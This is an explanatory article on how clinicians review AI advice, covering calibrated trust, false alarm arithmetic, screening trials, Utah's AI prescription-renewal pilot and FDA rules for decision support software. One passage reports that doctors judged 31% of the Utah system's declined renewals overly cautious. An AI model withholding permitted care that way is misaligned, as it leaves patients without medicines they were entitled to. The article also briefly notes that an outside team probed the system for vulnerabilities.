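# How clinicians review AI advice: calibrated trust, liability and the path to patients

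## Clinicians, AI advice and calibrated trust

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional information or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals have used it for decades, at first as simple rules that warned of drug allergies or clashing prescriptions. Much of it now uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from past cases. Most of these tools advise a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, and help or harm patients only through that person's decisions. Clinician review is the process in which the professional notices the output, works out what it means, and accepts, changes or rejects it before it affects the patient.

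For example, a patient might arrive at an emergency department after a fall, or with signs of a stroke, and have a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head. Software examines the images and shows some of them to the radiologist with the label "suspected hemorrhage", meaning bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist must then decide whether a bright patch is blood. If it is, the patient may need surgery, and a clot-dissolving drug could be dangerous. If it is a calcium deposit, mistaking it for blood could deny a stroke patient that drug.

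Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested one such tool on 844 emergency scans taken at a Danish hospital in the summer of 2021. Two senior neuroradiologists found bleeding in 63 of them. The tool flagged 55 of those 63, along with 203 scans that showed no bleeding, so about one in five of its flags at that hospital was correct. Thickening of the membrane around the brain explained 71 of the false flags, and calcium in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid, explained 58. A first-year trainee who read the same scans without the tool found 60 of the 63 bleeds and raised 72 false alarms. The study used version 1.0 of the tool, and version 3.0 has done much better in other studies.

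### The tools and the steps of review

The head-scan tool is an image reader, which marks a suspected finding or moves a scan up the queue. Risk scores turn vital signs, blood results and history from the patient's record into a number, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). An alert fires when the number crosses a threshold. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take a written description of a case and return possible diagnoses, a treatment plan or a draft note.

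These outputs differ in how easily a clinician can check them. When a tool marks a spot on a scan, the radiologist can look there. A risk score combines dozens of measurements into one figure, and the clinician can inspect them only if the tool also shows them. A language model's answer may contain several claims, some right and some wrong, so the clinician often has to edit it. Research has concentrated on diagnosis. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 11 concerned paperwork such as drafted notes and billing codes. In all 11, a professional had to check the output and sign it off.

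Review can fail at any step. The clinician first has to notice the output in time. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a different bleed detector, and seven complained of late or missing results. The clinician then has to interpret the output. A flag means that something resembles blood, and by itself it carries no information about the patient's history or earlier scans. The radiologist supplies those, examines the images, and decides. The last step is to record the decision. An override is a recorded decision not to follow an AI output. The record matters because a radiologist who weighed a flag and rejected it may sign the same report as one who never saw it.

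### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for discussing trust in AI comes largely from cockpits and control rooms. In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) start their history with Bainbridge's essay "Ironies of Automation", which describes how automation meant to raise efficiency can complicate the operator's work. They credit Muir with the first study explicitly centred on trust in automation, in 1987. Much of the later work builds on *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa.

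Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with the advice. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. A nurse may trust a sepsis score but have no time to open it. Clinicians may also follow advice they do not trust. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, 21 of the 65 radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI, which is a reason to follow a flag even without trusting it. Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, divide reliance into asking for a recommendation (reliance in a narrower sense) and following it (compliance).

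Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. Browne and colleagues treat it as nearly a synonym for over-reliance, but it is better seen as one of several causes, since a tired doctor may accept a wrong answer just because checking it takes time. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine, often after seeing the machine fail. Some studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians' trust collapsed after they encountered an error, even though the system was performing within its expected range.

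Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They also describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates better from worse performance. Specificity, a word that has another meaning in diagnostic testing, is how closely trust attaches to one function of the system, or to its performance at one moment. Both properties matter for the Danish tool. Seven of its eight misses were small bleeds, about 6 mm at most, so a radiologist could reasonably rely on a negative result as evidence against a large bleed but give it little weight against a tiny one. The radiologist ought to revise that judgment after an upgrade from version 1.0 to 3.0.

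People base trust on what a system has done (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). According to Lee and See, trust based on only one of these is fragile. A system's worst behaviour also strongly affects trust, and a small unpredictable fault can damage it more than a large constant one. People will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. In radiology, for example, a reader who knows that calcium in the choroid plexus triggers false flags can dismiss those flags quickly and save attention for the rest.

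Clinicians cannot tell by introspection whether their trust in AI is calibrated. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) notes that a direct test needs independent evidence of how the system performs. Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea measured only whether people felt their trust was calibrated. Those who did also reported relying on AI more, but the survey could not show whether that reliance was justified.

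### Why more trust is not always better

Lee and See begin with two accidents in which people trusted automation too much. Pilots did not take over as an autopilot flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

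A simple calculation supports the same conclusion in medicine. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head scans and 20 of them show bleeding, a prevalence of 2%. Its tool flags 90% of the scans with bleeding and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| | Bleeding | No bleeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Tool does not flag it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

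Sensitivity is the share of scans with bleeding that the tool flags, 18 of 20. Specificity is the share of scans without bleeding that it leaves unflagged, 882 of 980. Both figures start from the truth about the patient, which the radiologist does not yet know. The radiologist starts from the flag and needs the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong. Here it is 98 of 116, or about 84%. The false omission rate, the share of negative results that are wrong, is 2 of 884, or about 0.2%. (Many papers give the complements of these two, the positive and negative predictive values.) In general:

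False discovery rate = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ [(1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) + sensitivity × prevalence]

Calibrated trust here means treating a flag as a reason to look again, because it raises the chance of bleeding from 2% to only about 16%. A radiologist who believed every flag would diagnose 98 bleeds that do not exist. Dismissing every flag would be right 84% of the time, but it would lose the tool's help with 18 patients who are bleeding. Looking again takes time. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes a study in which falsely flagged scans took a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer to read. At that rate, 98 false flags would add about two hours of reading.

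The assumed 90% figures are reasonable for this technology. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) cites studies in real clinical conditions with sensitivities of 92% to 98.1% and specificities of 89.7% to 96%. Newer versions can exceed that specificity range. Antulov and colleagues cite two studies in which version 3.0 had a specificity of 99.5%. At that specificity, the 980 scans without bleeding would produce about 5 false flags instead of 98, and roughly one flag in five would be wrong.

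The share of flags that are wrong depends as much on prevalence as on the tool. If half of the 1,000 scans showed bleeding, the original tool would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so only 10% of its flags would be wrong. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of about 50%, mainly to keep the samples small. Some wards come close to that. In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026), 197 of 495 scans showed bleeding, and about 80% of the tool's flags were right even though its specificity was just 84.6%.

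A hospital can abandon an AI tool if far more of its flags are false than the manufacturer's figures suggested. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* (Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for blocked brain arteries that a US emergency department tried in September 2021. It caught both of the blockages among 48 patients and had a specificity of 92%, but 67% of its flags were false, and the hospital withdrew it. The manufacturer had reported that 95% to 98% of flags were correct, in groups where around half the patients had a blockage. Scaringi and colleagues attribute the radiologists' view that the tool was inaccurate to a cognitive bias, the "accuracy paradox". That seems a little unfair to the radiologists, since most of the flags they saw were false. Two blockages are also too few to establish the tool's sensitivity. Still, Scaringi and colleagues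 sensibly propose showing users the false discovery rate at their own hospital's prevalence. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), from five radiology societies, similarly advises practices to test a tool on local data and look carefully at its predictive values.

This makes trust surveys harder to interpret. Of the 65 radiologists Del Gaizo and colleagues questioned, 33 said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 2 said they trusted it when it did not. Clinicians who trust advice only when it agrees with them cannot use it to correct their mistakes. But where most flags are false, it is also reasonable to doubt a conflicting flag, and a survey of attitudes cannot show whether the doubt was justified. Strong and colleagues found that 57 of their 140 studies measured trust, mostly by self-report, and that only 6 measured its calibration.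 It is therefore hard to tell whether greater trust in a tool is good or bad without measuring what clinicians did with right and wrong advice.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated probabilities

Statisticians call a risk model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of sepsis, about 30 in 100 develop it. One common check is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, but the score also reflects how well the model separates patients who develop the condition from those who don't.

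A doctor can misjudge how far to trust a model even when its probabilities are well calibrated, for example by treating a 30% risk as near certainty. Another doctor may have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model, having learned from local audits that its "60%" means about 30% on their ward. A model can also be calibrated without being useful. One that gave every patient in the 1,000-scan example a 2% chance of bleeding would be perfectly calibrated overall but would not help anyone choose whom to examine first.

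Klontzas and colleagues warn that a model's output is not necessarily the true likelihood of a diagnosis, even when it looks like a probability. Many image-reading tools show only whether the output is above or below a threshold. An output of 0.6 is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7, and the hospital cannot always change the threshold. A model that is well calibrated in one hospital may also be poorly calibrated in another. For example, a model trained on scans of which half show bleeding will tend to overestimate the risk in a department where one scan in fifty does.

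### How clinicians came to override alerts

Clinicians dealt with false alarms long before machine learning arrived. Early decision support used fixed rules, such as showing a warning whenever a doctor prescribed a drug that matched an allergy in the record. These rules did not account for degrees of uncertainty. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) links the spread of these rules in the United States to the tens of billions of federal dollars that paid for electronic health records, which hospitals adopted before many known limitations were resolved.

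The alerts could prevent medication errors, but clinicians overrode most of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (2018) reports that the override rate for drug-allergy alerts at two large academic centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and attributes this to alerts that were not specific enough.

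The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in a clinician's response to an alert after repeated exposure to it. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is overload, with too much information and too little time, or desensitisation to a warning that has been wrong many times before. Lighter workloads would help with overload, while desensitisation calls for fewer repeats of the same poor alert. In either case, overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to override even the rare alert that is right. A high override rate is still weak evidence of bad judgment, because many of the overrides were justified. But Ancker and colleagues note that the harm from unjustified overrides has included serious adverse drug events and deaths.

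## Choosing where the clinician stands in the workflow

A hospital can have an AI alert interrupt a doctor halfway through a prescription. It can also have the clinician decide before seeing the AI's output, sign off hours later, or step in only when the software refers a case. This choice determines which of the AI's errors a clinician could catch and how much of their day they spend checking.

### Six arrangements

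| Arrangement | What the clinician can still catch | Cost in clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads first, AI second | Any AI error that conflicts with the clinician's own finding | A full read of every case, plus a second look at each disagreement |
| Both together | Errors in whatever the clinician actually checks | Up to a full read, less if the clinician leans on the AI |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Errors in the cases that still get a full read | Falls with the share of cases that get a lighter read or none |
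| AI replaces one of two readers | Whatever one reader would see | About half the readings, plus time to settle disagreements |
| Clinician signs off later | Errors visible in the record the AI produced | A review of the record, without the conversation with the patient |
| AI acts alone and refers exceptions | Errors in the referred cases, and in any sample checked afterwards | The referred cases and the sample |

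A radiologist who has already written "no bleeding" has an independent opinion to compare with the AI's flag. Reading first therefore gives the strongest check on the AI and lets the AI catch what the radiologist missed, but saves no time. It may also help in court, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's flag. A radiologist who sees the AI's output while reading may finish sooner, but nobody can tell afterwards what they would have concluded without it.

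Sorting by risk can set the order in which radiologists read scans, or it can decide which scans they read at all. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, the tool left 884 unflagged, and two of those showed bleeding. If the hospital uses the flags only to reorder the queue, a radiologist still reads all 1,000 scans and can find both bleeds, though those two patients may wait longer. If the hospital stops reading unflagged scans, radiologists have 88% fewer scans to read, but nobody finds the two bleeds.

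Hospitals can replace one reader with AI where two people already read each case, as in much of European breast screening, and a person still sees every scan. How much this reduces safety depends on whether the AI and the remaining radiologist miss the same cancers. If they do, the AI adds little as a second opinion, however accurate it is on average.

When an AI acts alone and refers only exceptions to clinicians, they don't see its confident mistakes. Hospitals can partly compensate by checking a random sample afterwards. With a 10% sample, any single error has a one-in-ten chance of being found. If the system makes the same kind of mistake ten times, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sampling can therefore reveal a recurring fault, but it does little to protect individual patients.

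### When review raises accuracy

It seems obvious that a check by a doctor can only help. But a doctor who can correct a wrong answer can also overturn a right one. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and the clinician corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share r of its right answers. Then:

Accuracy after review = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a, the AI's accuracy on its own, only when:

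(1 − a)c > a·r

If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a clinician corrects 40% of its errors but overrides 10% of its right answers, review lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The clinician fixes 40 of the 100 errors but makes 90 of the 900 right answers wrong, which leaves 850 right.

The same clinician would raise the accuracy of an AI that was right 70% of the time to 75%, but would leave the accuracy of an 80% AI unchanged. For review to improve accuracy, c ÷ r has to exceed a ÷ (1 − a), which is 4 for an 80% AI, 9 for a 90% AI and 19 for a 95% AI. As the AI improves, a reviewer therefore has to be more selective about which answers to override.

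A clinician who always substitutes their own answer for the AI's is only as accurate as they would be alone, so their review helps only if they are more accurate than the AI. To do better than either could alone, the clinician has to override the AI mainly when it is wrong. This requires trust with good resolution, in Lee and See's sense, and is much harder than being a good doctor.

The formula counts all errors equally, but errors in medicine rarely do equal harm. If leaving an AI error in place does L times as much harm as overriding a right answer, the condition becomes L(1 − a)c > a·r. In the 90% example, review does more good than harm once L is above 2.25. Review that sometimes delays a safe prescription but sometimes stops a dangerous one could easily meet that condition. The same doctor's c and r also change with the time available, the display, and what the doctor can see besides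 the AI's answer.

### Doctors with language models

In a well-known early trial, run in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use a language model as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference well within chance. Doctors with the model were slightly faster, but that could also have been chance.

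The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points, but the result suggests that doctors who had access to a model that diagnosed better than they did made little use of it. The doctors chose when to consult the model and what to ask it, so this was not quite a test of how they review AI advice.

The same year, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The combination tended to beat the more accurate of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI. The accuracy condition predicts this pattern for reviewers who cannot tell the AI's good answers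 from its bad ones.

Doctors did better in trials published in 2025. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a second trial by Goh and colleagues, covered decisions about treatment and follow-up rather than diagnosis. The 92 physicians scored about 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores with GPT-4 were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

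In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues worked with 70 clinicians to test whether the AI should give its opinion first or second. The clinician and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second, and 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, nor was the difference from the AI alone, so the trial gives no strong reason to prefer one order. It does suggest that a tool that lays out disagreements can be more useful than an ordinary chat window.

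None of these three trials found that doctors with a model did better than the model alone. However, all three used written cases, in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts. On a ward, the doctor may know that the patient looks much worse than the chart suggests, and such knowledge raises c. But the trials used GPT-4-generation models, and newer ones are considerably stronger. If a has risen since, reviewers now have to be more selective than the doctors in these trials were.

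### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

Breast screening has much better evidence, from real patients followed for two years. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

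In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk examinations, the program's marks on suspicious areas. MASAI thus combined three of the arrangements: the AI sorted the examinations, replaced the second reader on most of them, and advised the radiologists.

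The trial's interim results showed a 44% cut in screen-reading work, according to the cancer news site ecancer. If each scan needed two readings before and one or two afterwards, this cut means about one scan in eight still went to a second reader.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include tumours that readers missed and tumours that grew quickly after a clear scan.

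| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it succeeded. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, a difference of about 11 cancers in a group of about 53,000 women, but this difference was not statistically significant. News coverage often presented it as an established benefit. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger, with a p-value of 0.031 according to epocrates, a clinical reference service. In an earlier analysis, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives. Some of those additional cancers may have grown too slowly to ever harm the women, and later screening rounds will be needed to show how many.

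The epocrates summary also calls "AI-enabled single reading" a possible alternative to double reading. This phrase omits the second radiologist, whom the trial kept for the highest-risk scans. The MASAI results support using one radiologist instead of two for the lower-risk scans. The trial had no group in which the AI read alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist could also be removed safely, or how many errors that radiologist corrected or introduced.

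### Signing off later

Radiologists start with a finished scan, but in a consultation someone first has to question the patient, which takes up much of a doctor's time. Google researchers tested handing this part to an AI in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Their system, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician later reviews the file, edits it where needed, and authorises what the patient will be told. The researchers call this asynchronous oversight.

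The study used actors playing patients in 60 scripted scenarios. It compared g-AMIE with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of primary care physicians, both taking histories under the same restrictions as g-AMIE. The overseeing physicians strongly preferred g-AMIE's consultations, and the final decisions were better when the physicians started from its work. Oversight also took less of a physician's time than full consultations had in earlier research.

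The comparison somewhat favoured the AI because Google built g-AMIE to take a history while withholding all advice, whereas clinicians do not normally work this way and had little practice at it. The study shows that later sign-off can work with actors playing patients. It is harder to know how often physicians would catch a dangerous error in a long queue of real files.

A physician who signs off later can catch a diagnosis that does not fit the recorded symptoms, or notice that nobody asked about chest pain. They cannot see that the patient is short of breath, and the file may look complete even if the patient left something out. The physician can contact the patient again, but each call takes some of the time the arrangement was meant to save.

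### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI can eventually renew prescriptions without a clinician's signature. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions through a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials temporarily waive certain rules so a company can try out a technology. A patient picks a drug from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the system renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. The system may not start new drugs, change treatment or handle controlled substances.

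The state planned to withdraw physician checks in stages. At first a doctor must approve every renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in a newsletter on clinical AI, describes a design in which doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician. Other accounts describe the later stages differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* (2026) reports that the company checks 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

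A run of 250 renewals is short for this purpose. Even if doctors found no harmful errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 250), which would be too high for a drug that thousands of people take.

The pilot has moved slowly. Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in the first phase after about seven months, although the company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January through September, according to company data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and published by the radio station KUER in October.

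In May, the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew and passed the case to a clinician, doctors agreed with 69% of those decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

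The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds. The second doctor saw only the cases the first had held back, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, even though a second doctor might have objected to some renewals the first approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new drug from another clinic, either doctor could approve the renewal in good faith. The state considered this problem in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

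These figures also allow a rough test of the accuracy condition. If the second doctor was always correct and the first missed nothing, then the first doctor stopped a wrong renewal in 3% of the recommended cases and delayed a correct one in 6%. The review therefore caused twice as many errors as it prevented. But a request for more information usually delays a patient only briefly, while a wrong renewal can cause a dangerous interaction. The review was worthwhile if the wrong renewals were on average more than twice as harmful as the delays.

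About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked in April for it to be suspended immediately. The state instead set up a joint working group with the board, and in October it expanded the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually let AI provide care plans and drugs without human review. One, from Nolla Health, covers first prescriptions for acne, which goes further than renewing a drug a doctor has already chosen.

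Utah's officials have since drafted a law that would define what counts as review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft of 24 November. A licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the particular patient before it reached them, and have the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, or letting the output proceed unless someone stops it would not count. Neither would review by a clinician with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. By this standard, the later phases of the Doctronic pilot involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a sandbox agreement.

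The definition is useful outside Utah because it describes what a reviewer does rather than whether one exists. The name on a prescription is a poor guide to what the reviewer did. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, reports that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even in the phases when the AI decides independently.

### Whether every decision needs a clinician

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, opposes handing the decision over to AI. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool and physician oversight as essential whenever AI is used in patient care. In November the AMA announced a policy under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*, which distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.

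The best argument for this position is that a routine renewal can hide a clinical problem. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, points out that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue, a side effect has appeared or a new drug interacts with the old one. Most renewals raise none of these problems, but the doctor is there to catch the few that do, which an AI will miss if it asks the wrong questions. A doctor also risks losing their licence for careless decisions.

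The case for removing the clinician from some tasks starts with how prescription renewals work today. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, argues that Utah's experiment with AI renewals should be analyzed rather than dismissed. Many patients cannot easily reach or afford a doctor, many long-term prescriptions change little, and doctors who answer renewal requests by email do so unpaid, on top of a heavy administrative load. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets because no appointment was available does not benefit from the careful review a doctor would have given. For these patients, the AI should be compared with a hurried renewal or none at all.

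The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, wants to go much further. Its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), likens clinical AI to nurse practitioners and telemedicine, which also began under supervision. The comparison is partly fair, but nurse practitioners pass examinations and hold licences before they treat anyone. In Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), experts including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, say they do not oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. The institute also proposes requiring a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, so that safety data and not "professional turf wars" decide. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but a supermajority requirement would make it harder to restrict a system even when the safety data were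 bad.

Requiring a clinician on every decision is hard to defend if nobody measures what the clinician adds, and so is removing the clinician without knowing how many errors they catch. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals an hour corrects almost nothing and still makes the process look safe. Answering that kind of question for the second reader of most mammograms took MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women. The AMA itself accepts that evidence should decide how much authority an AI gets, in a framework that Bruce (2026) covers in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. In Utah, most of the measures that could show whether patients benefit are due only in the later phases, when doctors will no longer check every renewal.

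## Meeting the rules on clinician review

Utah's draft would define clinician review for one state. Nationally, whether a clinician can review a tool's advice has helped determine how the tool reaches the market since December 2016, when Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, that it works. To qualify, the software must be designed so that a professional can check the basis of its advice.

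Software that does not qualify for the exemption is a device, and usually needs the FDA's permission before it can be sold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the agency has authorised. Most reached the market after their makers showed that the devices were "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. An exempt tool may get its first outside check from the hospital, or from the clinician who reads its advice.

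### The four criteria

The exemption covers a software function only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
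4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in guidance that is not legally binding. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information. It treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them fails the first criterion. Software that analyses medical images fails it too. The Danish head-scan tool would therefore be a device in the US, even though a radiologist can check its flags by looking at the scan.

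Under the second criterion, the information must come from medically accepted sources, such as guidelines, peer-reviewed studies and approved drug labels. The third excludes software that advises patients or their carers, and software that replaces or directs a professional's judgment. The FDA considers a list of options, ranked or not, to be support, but treats a single specific diagnosis or treatment as a directive.

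Developers have to do the most to meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that they state what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients. They should also list the information it needs and explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, including what data they used and what clinical studies found. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected inputs. Developers may take another approach if it also makes independent review possible. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion however much the developer discloses, because the professional is unlikely to have time to use the information.

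This criterion concerns whether the software lets clinicians check its advice. Developers do not have to show that clinicians do so, or that checking makes decisions more accurate. The FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests would be suitable, at a public briefing in March transcribed in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

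### What changed in January 2026

Critics of the FDA's September 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that were not in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued a new version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, after deleting some leftover wording about urgent decisions. The table compares the new version with the 2022 text, as reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

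| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | Same leniency, where a single score is clinically appropriate |
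| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth |
| Explaining the algorithm | Summary of its logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and when time is short | More likely when time is short |

The new leniency towards single recommendations is called enforcement discretion. The software legally remains a device, but the FDA does not intend to apply the device rules to it. Developers have less security under this policy than under the exemption, because the agency could change the policy without Congress.

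The policy depends on when only one option is "clinically appropriate", but the FDA does not define that phrase, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. This is a serious gap, because the clinician often has to decide whether there is more than one reasonable option. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. A doctor could often choose among several antibiotics in such a case. Another example is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". A clinician can confirm that only by considering the alternatives, which the software may not show.

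The change on urgency has less effect than the table might suggest, because urgent software still fails one criterion and does not qualify for enforcement discretion. A tool that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can qualify, but not if it predicts them within 24 hours. At the March briefing, Deoras added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours might still pass, so the result depends on whether the clinician has time to think.

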